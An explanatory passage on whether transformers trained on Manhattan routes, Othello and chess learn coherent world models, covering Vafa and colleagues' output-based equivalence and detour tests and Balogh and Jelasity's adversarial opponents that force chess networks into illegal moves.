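Some tests use only a network's outputs, without probes or edits. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east", and the network learned to predict the next direction. Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random variations in street lengths, and some on random walks.

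These networks scored well on the usual measures. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection with 91–99% accuracy, against 10% for an untrained network. Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same turns are possible after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. They counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

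They also tested the networks with detours. At each step, a random legal turn had some chance of replacing the network's choice, and the network then had to find a new route to the destination.

| Training routes | Location probe | Same place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variations | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
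| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The test of equivalent routes is strict because a single difference fails a pair, and a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a difference. The network trained on random walks failed half the pairs, but its success rate was 100% when 10% of the turns were detours. That rate fell to 74% when three-quarters of the turns were detours, and to 51% when the detours were the legal turns to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

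Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by this network's routes, and had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. As a baseline, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the strange streets in the network's map.

High rates of legal moves can also come from easy cases. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random without tracking the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

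On Othello, the output tests agree with the interventions. The network trained on random games did well at recognising equivalent positions and kept making legal moves after detours. The network trained on championship games did badly at both, although Vafa and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly on the older measures.

### Forcing chess networks into illegal moves

In February 2026, Balogh and Jelasity published a more aggressive output test for chess, in which an opponent makes only legal moves but chooses them to lead the network into an illegal reply. The opponent made all 24 of their networks play illegal moves, although those trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time in ordinary test games.

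This is partly because a game offers many chances to fail. A network with an error rate of 0.25% per move would make at least one illegal move in about 17% of games with 75 replies. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also let the opponent play random legal moves. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against this random opponent, and in 97% against an opponent that looked for the move most likely to cause an illegal reply.

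A third opponent chose the moves that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should also have increased the network's errors. But this opponent caused an illegal move in only 54% of games, less often than random play. Of those illegal moves, only 14% would have been legal on the board read by the probe. (The paper's text reverses this figure's meaning, but its table caption fits the conclusion.) The probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the other 86%.

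Networks trained on human games seemed harder to beat at first. When play began from familiar openings, the strongest opponent beat the network trained on the most games less than 40% of the time, but after 60 random opening moves, the same opponent beat it 86% of the time. The network had apparently learned to stay in familiar positions, where legal moves are easier to predict.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading of the board with those that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two were almost at right angles in every network, which they interpret as evidence that the two tasks use separate parts of the activation vector. But they probed the last layer, where only the output step remains. A network could have used the board in earlier layers to choose its move and still have a copy of it at the end. The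 Othello edits began in the middle of the network, and repeating them on these chess networks would be a fairer test of whether the board has any effect.

### How a network can pass the probe and fail the other tests

A location probe tests whether the activations identify an intersection, but a map also includes which streets leave each intersection. A network that has learned some of those streets incorrectly can identify every location and still give impossible directions.

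The network's output can also depend on information that the probe ignores. Suppose two routes to the same corner produce the vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.9), where the first number identifies the corner and the second reflects the route taken. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives the same correct answer for both. If the network scores the turn "north" with weights (1, −1), the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so it may accept the turn after one route and reject it after the other. The network does use the location, since editing the first number would change its output, but it doesn't treat the two routes as leading to the same place.
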